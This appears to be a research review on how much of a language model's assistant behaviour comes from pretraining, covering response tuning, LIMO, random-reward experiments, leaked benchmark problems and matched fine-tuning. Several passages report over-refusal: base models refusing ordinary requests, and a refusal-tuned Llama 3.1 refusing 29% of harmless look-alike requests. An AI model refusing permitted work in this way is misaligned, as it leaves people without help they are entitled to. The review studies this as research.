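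That explanation fits the rates, but the models differed in how they refused. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, or claimed not to understand the request, while Qwen's and Gemma's were often close to those of a chat model. Removing r had little effect on refusals in the LLaMA base model. Kissane and colleagues suggest that LLaMA may simply be less capable. Size can't fully explain the difference, because the Qwen model has one fourteenth as many weights as the LLaMA model. Chat-like text in Qwen's corpus would explain the resemblance well, but a comparison with a single older model is weak evidence.

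### Gibberish from chat markers

Kissane and colleagues were surprised to find that Qwen1.5's base model had no trouble with the Qwen chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report the opposite for a later model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which produced "token-level gibberish" when given prompts in the chat template. They conclude that the base model can't parse the template's special tokens and that the chat format comes from later training. To get usable responses, they introduced each question with a plain instruction to answer it.

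This is a side remark in a paper on another subject and gives no failure rate, so it is hard to compare with the Qwen1.5 result. The two tests used models of different generations and sizes. Kissane and colleagues always took the most probable next token, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sampled at random in most of their experiments, which makes a weak model more likely to go wrong. A software error is also possible.

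Even if the finding is right, it concerns the markers, not the instruction data. Alibaba says that Qwen3's corpus contains synthetic questions, answers and instructions, but doesn't say that they were formatted with the chat template. If they were plain text, as Liu and colleagues suspect for Qwen2.5-Math, the model would have seen many requests followed by answers but very few markers. Ai2 deliberately did this with Olmo 3 by removing the template from the conversations in its training data. The gibberish is good evidence that Qwen3-1.7B-Base saw few markers in training, but it doesn't show that the model was trained without instruction data.

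### LIMO's 817 examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended LIMA's argument from conversation to mathematical reasoning. They tuned a model on 817 problems with detailed solutions, and it scored 94.8% on MATH and 57.1% on AIME, the competition DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero. They report 59.2% and 6.5% for earlier models tuned on about a hundred times as many examples.

Ye and colleagues selected the 817 problems from tens of millions. They first discarded those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems on which stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed, and chose among these for variety. So although the examples were few, choosing them took a lot of filtering, much of it done with models that other companies had already trained to reason.

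LIMO's explanation, called the LIMO hypothesis, is that a small number of good demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. The paper argues that LIMA could rely on a general text corpus, whereas LIMO needed the large amounts of mathematics in newer corpora such as Qwen's. This is a weaker claim about pretraining than LIMA's because it explicitly depends on a specialized corpus. It also implies that the same examples should work far better on a newer Qwen model than on an older one.

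But a difference between generations wouldn't show that knowledge was the cause. Between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, Alibaba increased the corpus from 3 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, collected more mathematics and code, improved its filters and added more text written by tuned models. At least four explanations would fit a larger gain from 817 examples:

- **Knowledge:** the newer model knows more mathematics, as Ye and colleagues propose.
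- **Reasoning text:** it has trained on more step-by-step solutions, so the examples only have to prompt it to write longer ones.
- **Instruction data:** it has trained on more questions paired with answers and already tends to respond to a problem by solving it.
- **Leaked problems:** its corpus contains more of the test questions, perhaps with their solutions.

Only the first matches the LIMO hypothesis as Ye and colleagues state it, though the second is close. If the third is true, LIMO is another case in which a small tuning set completes a much larger one. If the fourth is true, the scores are misleading.

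It also matters whether the starting model had been instruction-tuned. Alibaba tuned Qwen2.5's chat models on more than a million examples, then applied two stages of reinforcement learning. Training such a model on 817 more examples can show that it needs little further training to reason at length, but not how a base model behaves after 817 examples. In the notation used for LIMA, the result would be a value of S(D, n) with n above a million.

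### Random rewards and unfinished problems

Experiments that reward a model at random help separate these explanations. If a coin toss decides the rewards in reinforcement learning, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so the model can't learn any mathematics from them. Any lasting improvement must draw on something the model could already do.

The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes a debate that began with two 2025 papers, *Spurious Rewards* and *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. If researchers had tested only Qwen with correct rewards, they might have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to learning from those rewards.

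*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, for example, a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one of 90% can rise to 100%. Even random updates could therefore favor what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often leads to correct answers. On this account, the reasoning habits come from pretraining, and the random rewards only make them more frequent.

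*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead points to leaked test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. A model could not work out the exact endings of that many problems from their beginnings, so Qwen had almost certainly trained on much of the test. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the corpus, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Alibaba released the model.

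*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar. This similarity is less serious than a leaked test, but it also makes a high MATH score weaker evidence that a model can solve new problems. LIMO's 94.8% on MATH deserves the same caution if its starting model came from the Qwen2.5 family. Memorization is a less obvious explanation for LIMO's AIME score, since the partial-prompt figures are for MATH-500.

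A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. Later work suggests the effect is less specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo 2 checkpoint random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction seems to elicit useful behavior, which random updates can then reinforce.

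These studies provide strong evidence that leaked problems inflate Qwen2.5-Math's scores on MATH-500, and reasonable evidence that existing reasoning patterns account for some of the rest. They don't separate the effects of knowledge, reasoning text and instruction data, and a question followed by a worked solution from Qwen2-72B-Instruct contains all three.

### From behavior back to the data

A base model that answers every bare question and refuses harmful requests politely is acting like an assistant, whatever its developer calls it. This is enough to disqualify it as a neutral starting point for measuring what tuning adds. Finding out which data caused the behavior is harder. By Bayes' rule, observing the behavior changes the odds that a corpus contained instruction data as follows:

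new odds = old odds × P(behavior | instruction data) / P(behavior | no instruction data)

The ratio may be close to 1 for refusals, since LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests with almost no chatbot text in its corpus. It is probably much higher for answering bare questions, but Liu and colleagues tested no model whose corpus predates ChatGPT, so the denominator is unknown. Normal base-model behavior is also weak evidence that a corpus contains no chatbot text. DeepSeek-V3-Base looked like a nearly pure base model in their test, yet its corpus contained scraped chatbot answers.

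To identify the cause, researchers have to change the training data. Liu and colleagues partly did this with Llama 3.2 3B. They took a version that had continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, then made a second version by training it further on joined questions and answers. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model but worked much better on both of these versions. Mathematical web pages alone were enough for a large improvement, so the question-and-answer form isn't necessary. But the second version had also trained on more mathematics than the first, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the form. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same problems and solutions, one on questions with answers and the other on continuous prose, then test both on bare questions unrelated to mathematics.

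## Llama 2 and the first OLMo: tuning without instructions

Changing the pretraining data is expensive, so most researchers can only choose their base models carefully. John Hewitt and three colleagues at Stanford did this in 2024, while studying how little training it takes to make a base model follow instructions. Their results would mean less if developers had already instruction-tuned the models during pretraining, and they couldn't be sure that Meta hadn't done this with Llama 2 7B, the stronger of their two models. They therefore also ran their main training experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, Ai2's first OLMo model. They report that its pretraining "intentionally" included no instruction data.

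### Where the assurance comes from

In a footnote, Hewitt and colleagues cite "public communication" for the claim, referring to a question that Hewitt posted on GitHub, where Ai2 maintains the code for Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus. In the title, Hewitt asks whether the version of Dolma used for the first OLMo contains "explicitly instruction-following data". Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / allenai/dolma issues and pull requests* lists the question as issue 177, with three comments. Hewitt and colleagues do not report searching the corpus themselves.

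Ai2's documentation supports the assurance. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia as sources, but no instruction sets or synthetic text. Ai2 filtered web pages for quality with hand-written rules instead of classifiers, so no filter could favor instruction-like pages. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes training the 7-billion-weight model on 2.46 trillion tokens, slightly more than one pass through a sample of Dolma. Ai2 then lowered the learning rate to zero over 1,000 further steps, or about 4 billion tokens, again using Dolma, so this first OLMo had no special midtraining mix.

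Web scraping is the only remaining route of the four by which assistant-like text can enter a corpus, and the word "intentionally" doesn't exclude it. Dolma's web text comes from 25 Common Crawl snapshots. The last is labeled 2023-06, which probably means about February 2023, since Common Crawl labels snapshots by year and week. The dataset's page, Ai2's *Dolma* (2023), gives March 2023 as the cutoff for the web text and the Reddit posts. ChatGPT had been public for about four months by then.

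Dolma probably contained little chatbot text. Hugging Face's count of expressions typical of ChatGPT stayed flat until snapshot 2023-14, which is later than any in Dolma. Šekrst found traces of chatbot text in Dolma v1.7, but that later version has additional sources, some of them newer. Soldaini and colleagues removed data-heavy files such as JSON and CSV, the usual formats for sharing instruction sets, but stray copies on GitHub in other formats could have survived. They acknowledge that nobody can fully inspect a corpus of this size.

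The first OLMo may also have seen fewer answered questions than LLaMA did. Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways of turning Reddit threads into training documents. The models did best when each post and each reply was a separate document, so questions in the Reddit data don't appear next to their answers. The corpus also had no separate copy of Stack Exchange until Ai2 added one in v1.7. Forum and help pages in the web crawl still contained many questions with answers.

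### Training on answers alone

Instruction tuning makes the average of −log p(response | instruction) small. Response tuning, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, replaces every instruction with an empty string, so for k responses the average becomes:

(1/k) Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

Instruction tuning teaches a model p(response | instruction), or which answer belongs to which request, while response tuning teaches only p(response), or what answers look like in general. If a response-tuned model gives a recipe when asked for one, it can't have learned to connect the request with the recipe from its tuning data. In an informal account, Hewitt recalls expecting "a nonsense model" and running the experiment only to make sure that it didn't work.

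The researchers used LIMA's examples, 1,030 in their copy, and trained each model five times. They tested the models with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares two answers to the same instruction, with a correction for its preference for longer answers. They compared each model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, so a 50% win rate would mean that the model did just as well without instructions in its training examples.

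Without tuning, Llama 2 won 2.4% of its comparisons, and response tuning raised this to 43.3%. OLMo went from 4.7% to 43.7%.

Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which could teach the model the connection between questions and answers. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to find 99 such answers and rewrite them without the restatement. When they repeated both kinds of tuning on OLMo, the response-tuned model won 43.3% of the time against the instruction-tuned one, although the five runs varied more than before. So restated questions don't explain the result.

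### Ranking the right answer first

If base models already connect requests with answers, why do they rarely answer? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model prefers the right answer to other answers, but considers text that isn't an answer at all more probable than either. They tested the first half of this idea by drawing two instruction–response pairs at random from Alpaca and checking whether

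p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ belongs to the other pair. A model that ignored the instruction would get this right half the time.

| | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking for either model. Response tuning could still work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to another request, 10⁻²⁰ to the recipe and 10⁻²⁵ to an answer about tax law. If tuning makes every answer-like text 10⁸ times as probable, the recipe rises to 10⁻¹² and becomes the most probable of the three, while the tax answer rises only to 10⁻¹⁷. The model now answers the request, although the tuning taught it nothing about recipes or taxes.

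A model can often pass the ranking test just by matching topics, though. A passage about mascarpone is more likely than one about tax law after any text that mentions tiramisu. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which tend to fall as a response gets longer, so a short wrong answer can beat a long right one. A score of 80.4% could therefore overstate or understate how well the model understands requests. The response-tuned models' answers are better evidence, because those answers had to do what the instruction asked.

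### Tuning on poems, recipes and chess

To test whether the model only needs to learn what a good answer looks like, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the models on a single narrow task whose responses have the wrong form for most requests. The table gives win rates against the same LIMA-tuned opponents.

| Tuning data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
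| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every task except chess produced a model that often answered general requests. When asked how the US states got their names, the model tuned on poems wrote that most names come from geographical features or early settlers. The model tuned on recipes gave a hyphen-bulleted list of states, like the ingredient lists in its training data. The model tuned on mathematics used its training style for problems that resembled GSM8K. It wrote fairly normal answers to most other requests, though it usually ended them with four hash signs and a number, the way GSM8K marks a final answer.

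The chess models almost always produced a chess game, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, so the model learns to start every response with one of them. The chess data also differs from the other sets in its inputs, which give only the two players' ratings. The other four sets pair a description in words with a text that fits it. For example, the poetry inputs say "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the recipe inputs name a dish. This pairing may teach a model to treat its input as a request. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

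The results for poems and recipes are the most relevant to the claim about ordinary text, because people wrote those responses for other people. After training on 571 poems, OLMo wins about 22% of its comparisons. The poems contain no explanations, advice or friendly openings, so it probably learned those from its pretraining corpus. The form of the answers matters too, since this win rate is only half of what response tuning achieved.

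### Three rules in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues found that a base model would choose most of a tuned model's tokens by itself. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the remaining changes could be complicated. A weak chess program might make the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very hard.

To show that the changes can be simple, they wrote a tiny language model by hand and multiplied its probabilities by those of Llama 2 7B. For each possible next token w after a text x,

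p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score s, which multiplies its weight by eˢ:

- **Ending:** the score of the token that ends a response rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens.
- **Fixed changes:** 15 tokens get the same adjustment at every step. "I" gets −5, for example, which divides its weight by about 148, while an exclamation mark and several formatting symbols get +1.
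- **Repetition:** every token already used in the response gets −1.5, which divides its weight by about 4.5.

The combined model won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version. It won 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The penalty on "I" exists because base models used the word to refuse requests for no good reason. This fits the earlier finding that base models without much chatbot text in their corpus sometimes refuse.

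None of the rules depends on the content of the request, so the connection between request and answer must come from Llama 2. The rules take about 20 lines of Python, a very short program by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition. But the researchers who wrote the rules chose and adjusted them by watching how the model failed on a separate set of 56 instructions, so some knowledge of good answers went into them. They also think a model is unlikely to learn these rules in narrow tuning. They didn't try the adapter on OLMo, so this part of the study has no control for instruction data in pretraining.

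### A parallel study on newer models

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested response tuning at about the same time. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 in two sizes and Mistral 7B v0.3. The responses came from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, the last a set of 15,000 examples written by people. Three students rated the models' answers to 805 instructions. The table gives the share of answers they rated acceptable when the tuning data came from LIMA.

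| Base model | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 87% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 92% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 83% | 86% |

These ratings complement Hewitt and colleagues' win rates because they don't depend on a comparison with another model. They also suggest that instructions mostly help with details. For example, both versions of Llama 3.1 could write exam questions on thermodynamics with keywords, but only the instruction-tuned one put the keywords after each question and separated them with semicolons, as the prompt required.

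In another test, An and colleagues mixed refusals into the responses, again without the requests that had led to them, so the training didn't show the model which requests to refuse. With 500 refusals added to LIMA's responses, Llama 3.1's average refusal rate for unsafe requests rose from 38% to 85%, higher than the 77% for the version trained on full pairs. Mistral's rose only from 24% to 41%, compared with 69% for full pairs. Llama 3.1 also refused 29% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, instead of 12%.

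Response tuning can use text that wasn't written as an answer. An and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 news passages in a friendly assistant's tone, then trained Llama 3.1 on them. GPT-4 scored the tuned model's answers at 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 after response tuning on LIMA. Because the passages had been rewritten, this wasn't a test of tuning on ordinary news.

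An and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these four base models did not disclose the pretraining data, but argue that the corpora can't have contained much text in their chat template, since the untuned models answered so badly. This is a reasonable inference about the template, but it is little evidence about requests and answers in plain text, the form Ai2 later chose for Olmo 3. The four models alone therefore provide little evidence about premise 3.

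An and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the first OLMo. The response-tuned version won 37% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one. It refused 68% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned version, but they give no rate for OLMo without the added refusals. They rely on Hewitt and colleagues for the contents of OLMo's corpus, but they drop the word "intentionally" and write that no such data were included. So two studies use OLMo as a control, but both depend on the same GitHub thread and on Ai2's documentation.

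### How much the second model settles

Llama 2 and OLMo are more informative together than separately because their corpora could contain different kinds of instruction data. Llama 2's corpus predates ChatGPT but could include curated instruction sets. OLMo's corpus has no curated sets among its listed sources, but it includes a few months of web text from after ChatGPT's release. If response tuning depended on curated instruction sets, OLMo should have done much worse, and if it depended on ChatGPT's answers, Llama 2 should have. The two models reached almost the same win rate. Different kinds of contamination would produce this result only by coincidence, so the more likely explanation is something the two corpora share, such as questions and answers that people write for each other.

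Both corpora could still contain instruction or chat data by accident. Llama 2's, for example, could include scraped output from earlier models such as GPT-3. If just one token in 2.7 million of OLMo's corpus were such data, the total would match the size of LIMA's tuning set, though text spread so thinly over pretraining probably has much less effect than the same text in a tuning run.

The win rates also don't measure S(ordinary text, 1,000). OLMo's 43.7% win rate is against its own instruction-tuned version, which may itself be a poor assistant. OLMo could therefore match Llama 2's win rate and still be the weaker model, as Hewitt and colleagues describe it. This makes the control stronger evidence about where the connection between requests and answers comes from than about how good an assistant a thousand examples can produce.

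The control works only with the February 2024 model. In April 2024, Ai2 released OLMo 1.7-7B, which VentureBeat's *AI2's open source OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset, two-stage curriculum* presented as an update to the same model. According to Ai2, the new version of Dolma included 16.5 billion tokens of Flan, about 1% of the training mix, with line breaks between each instruction and its answer. Repeating these experiments on the updated model would therefore not provide the assurance that Hewitt had asked for.

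## Fifty-six base models tuned on the same data before comparison

Few base models are documented well enough to serve as a control, as the first OLMo did for Llama 2. Another approach is to give models with different corpora the same further training before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* to explain why newer models do better on exams. The same method could show how much tuning a model needs if its corpus contained little instruction data.

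### Training on the test task

Training on the test task means using knowledge about an evaluation while training a model. Examples include adding instruction data to pretraining and rewriting pretraining text as questions and answers, as Stability AI did for StableLM 2. A developer can also do it indirectly by testing data mixes and keeping the one with the best benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3. An earlier abstract on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page for *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* defined the term more narrowly, as including task-relevant data in pretraining.

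The wider definition includes data selection, which some developers now aim directly at benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, training a classifier to predict the ranking, and keeping the top 10% of tokens. Pretraining on the selected data prepares a model for the benchmarks even if the data contains no test questions or chatbot answers.

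Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task malpractice. It gives a model practice at the kind of work the test requires, whereas leakage, which everyone agrees is wrong, gives it the test's own questions. Developers also have good reason to train this way, because predicting the next token is quite different from answering questions. The researchers doubt that anyone could detect or prevent the practice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organizers didn't ban such training, so other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is matched fine-tuning, which gives every model the same task-relevant training before the test.

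### Separating age from compute

The 56 models have between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Hugging Face's leaderboard lists all of them as pretrained, and their technical reports don't mention fine-tuning. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute C, in arithmetic operations, as 6 × weights × training tokens. By this measure, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B are close, at 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³, because the smaller model trained on far more text.

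They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices such as Alibaba's use of instruction data in Qwen's pretraining. For each benchmark, they then fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- **A** is the model's accuracy.
- **r** is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions.
- **α × max(0, log C − cₑ)** is the contribution of compute. It is zero until log C reaches cₑ, the point where models start to beat guessing, and then rises by α for each unit of log C.
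- **θN** is the contribution of age. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
- **ε** is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If an older and a newer model used the same compute, the terms for compute and guessing cancel out, and the expected difference in accuracy is θ. Models from one family share much of their data and design, so the researchers treated each family as a group when calculating statistical significance.

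They fitted the equation to the models as released and again after fine-tuning every model on the same data. The fine-tuning data for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks (30 million tokens). For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens). Each model trained on the data three times.

| Gap between newer and older models at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
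|---|---|---|
| As released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| After matched fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The first two gaps favor the newer models and are statistically significant. The last two are not significant, and the one on MMLU slightly favors the older models.

The gap closed because older models gained much more from the same tuning. Many of them started at the level of guessing and gained more than ten points, while most newer models gained little. Earlier exposure would produce this pattern, since a model that has already practiced a task has less to learn from more practice. Tuned models with more compute still scored higher, and the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in their MMLU scores, so the results don't fit the alternative explanation that the groups converged because scores hit a ceiling.

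Tuning also changed comparisons between model families. Before tuning, Pythia, which was pretrained on the Pile, did no better than guessing at any size, and Qwen1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2. After tuning, all three followed nearly the same trend, so Qwen1.5's apparent lead probably came from earlier training on similar data.

The tuning settings could have favored the older models. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse at the standard learning rate, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. For MMLU, they also tried five rates and gave each newer model the best one, while the older models kept their original settings. This moved θ only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

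### Recreating the gap

If newer models are ahead because they trained on the task, training older models on it should give them the same lead over untuned ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on older models trained with at least as much compute as the smallest newer model. They tuned a copy of each once on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead, perhaps because not every newer model had trained on the task. A further round of tuning for both groups reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

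They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by compute and accuracy. With GSM8K scores, it was right 73.9% of the time before the older models were tuned on 64,000 examples and 52.5% of the time after, when guessing would give 50%.

The other check changed the test instead of the models. The researchers rewrote HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in the format of MMLU, which lists all four answer options and has the model pick one. Both tests normally use cloze scoring, in which the model doesn't see the options together. A program measures how probable each option is as a continuation and counts the most probable as the model's answer.

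| Gap between newer and older models | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 points | 11.4 points |
| Multiple choice, after matched fine-tuning | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the middle row are significant. The questions were the same in every row, so memorized test questions can't easily explain why a large gap appeared with the new format. The reverse change, switching MMLU to cloze scoring, shrank the gap to 0.8 points. Newer models were better at choosing among listed options but didn't clearly know more.

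This result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, because the models already had the knowledge and the tuning mostly taught them a format. It doesn't show that a small set of examples is enough to teach the format, since the researchers used about a hundred times as many as LIMA did.

### The causal assumptions

An appendix states the assumptions needed to conclude that training on the test task is the cause. The date of training (N) influences the compute (C) and the amount of training on the test task (T), compute may also influence T, and all three influence accuracy. Nobody can observe T, because developers rarely disclose their data and it isn't clear which data count. Fine-tuning every model on the same data avoids this problem by setting T to the same value t for all of them, an intervention written as do(T = t).

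This method assumes that tuning after pretraining has roughly the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining, and that the effect saturates, so a model that saw task data in pretraining doesn't stay ahead. The classifier's failure is some evidence for the first assumption. For the second, the researchers point out that the older models caught up.

Under these assumptions, training on the test task accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K. Everything else accounts for an estimated −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Given that standard error, either group could have a real advantage of up to about six points on GSM8K.

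In *MiniCPM*, doubling the later tuning did not make up for leaving tuning data out of annealing, which gives some reason to doubt that later tuning can always replace earlier exposure. However, that tuning was general, while matched fine-tuning trains models on the task itself.

The effect of tuning also depends on how well the tuning data match the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the tuned models on five harder benchmarks without changing the tuning data. The gap nearly disappeared on two of them and was no longer significant on a third. It remained significant on MMLU Pro, where it fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest MATH problems, where it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Most of the tuning questions had four answer options, while MMLU Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

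### Tuning models before ranking them

Two of the researchers continued this work in Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tuned 61 base and instruction-tuned models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 tuned models, and checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks − share in opposite order

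The average τ rose from 0.52 before tuning to 0.76 after, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before tuning and 88% after. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of tuning raised τ only to 0.61.

Much of the agreement reflects differences in model size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. A base model's ability to predict new web text and paper abstracts before tuning was a good guide to its benchmark rank after tuning (τ = 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, the figure was 0.51. Text prediction therefore seems to be a better indicator of a base model's potential than its untuned exam scores.

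Matched fine-tuning needs a suitable training set, and many benchmarks don't have one. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use reinforcement learning instead. They first train a model on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27% on mathematics. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Part of the base model's improvement may come from Qwen's unusual pretraining, since random rewards also raise its scores, but they found a similar pattern with Llama models.

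When they tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Any measurement of S(D, 1,000) should therefore use several tuning sets.

### A learning-curve test for assistant behavior

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models without tuning and after tuning on at least 100,000 examples. The claim about small tuning sets concerns the sizes in between, for which they report results only for the older models. Before tuning, the older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute to score above chance on MMLU. This threshold fell by a little more than half after 6,400 examples, and to one twenty-third of the original after 64,000. So even for multiple-choice questions, several thousand examples were far from enough for the smaller models. But these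 figures come from checkpoints within a longer run, and a run planned for 6,400 examples might have done better.

A similar test could measure assistant behavior, though no published study seems to have done this. Researchers would take older and newer base models and tune copies of each on 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 general requests with good responses. They would grade all the models' answers to the same open-ended prompts on one scale, plot S(D, n), and fit the regression separately at each n. This would give θ(n), the newer models' lead at equal compute after tuning on n examples.

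As a simple model, suppose that earlier exposure is worth k tuning examples:

S(newer, n) = S(older, n + k)

If k is 5,000, then at n = 10 the newer model has in effect trained on 5,010 examples and the older one on 10. At n = 10,000, the totals are 15,000 and 10,000, and the difference in behavior would probably be small. At n = 100,000, it would be very hard to detect. Matched fine-tuning on a large set can therefore make two models equal even if one would have been far behind after a thousand examples. *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (2023) supports the idea of such a head start, since it found that instruction-tuned models needed up to 75% less data to learn new tasks.

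| Newer models' lead, θ(n) | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| None at any n | Differences in the corpora matter little for assistant behavior. |
| Present at 0, gone by 100 | Newer models have a head start that a very small tuning set can replace. |
| Present at 1,000, gone by 10,000 | Small-set results on newer models overstate what ordinary text prepares a model to do. |
| Still present at 10,000 | Newer corpora are better in other ways, or early instruction data has effects that later tuning can't reproduce. |
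| Negative at large n | Earlier exposure makes a model harder to retrain, or older corpora had some other advantage. |

The first two patterns would support the original claim only if the older models' scores had also mostly leveled off by 1,000 examples. Otherwise, the two groups could have equal scores because both are still poor assistants.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* comes closest to this design. It tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and one of its tests measured instruction following. On each task, the better base model stayed ahead as the number of examples grew. An analysis of Llama 3's mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions found that most of the improvement in format came within 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. But the study didn't match models by compute. Llama 3 8B used more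 than eight times as much compute as Llama 2 7B, so a lead for Llama 3 wouldn't reveal much about instruction data in its corpus.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, report results for ten base models, each tuned on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. They also tuned three of the models, including the first OLMo and Qwen2.5, on 20,000 examples and found no consistent gain in accuracy. This is modest evidence that gains from tuning can level off early, even in a model pretrained mostly on ordinary text. However, they didn't compare the models by earlier exposure to instruction data, and most of their tests were exams or programming problems, though two tested open-ended answers.

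Exam results can't settle the question for chat. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left IFEval, which tests instruction following, out of their additional benchmarks because they were evaluating base models. *LIMIT* (2023) found that models tuned on larger instruction datasets did better on standard benchmarks than models tuned on LIMA's examples, even when the tuning used only 1,000 to 5,000 examples from those datasets, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned models' open-ended answers. A group of models could therefore catch up on MMLU and still be worse at conversation, or the reverse.

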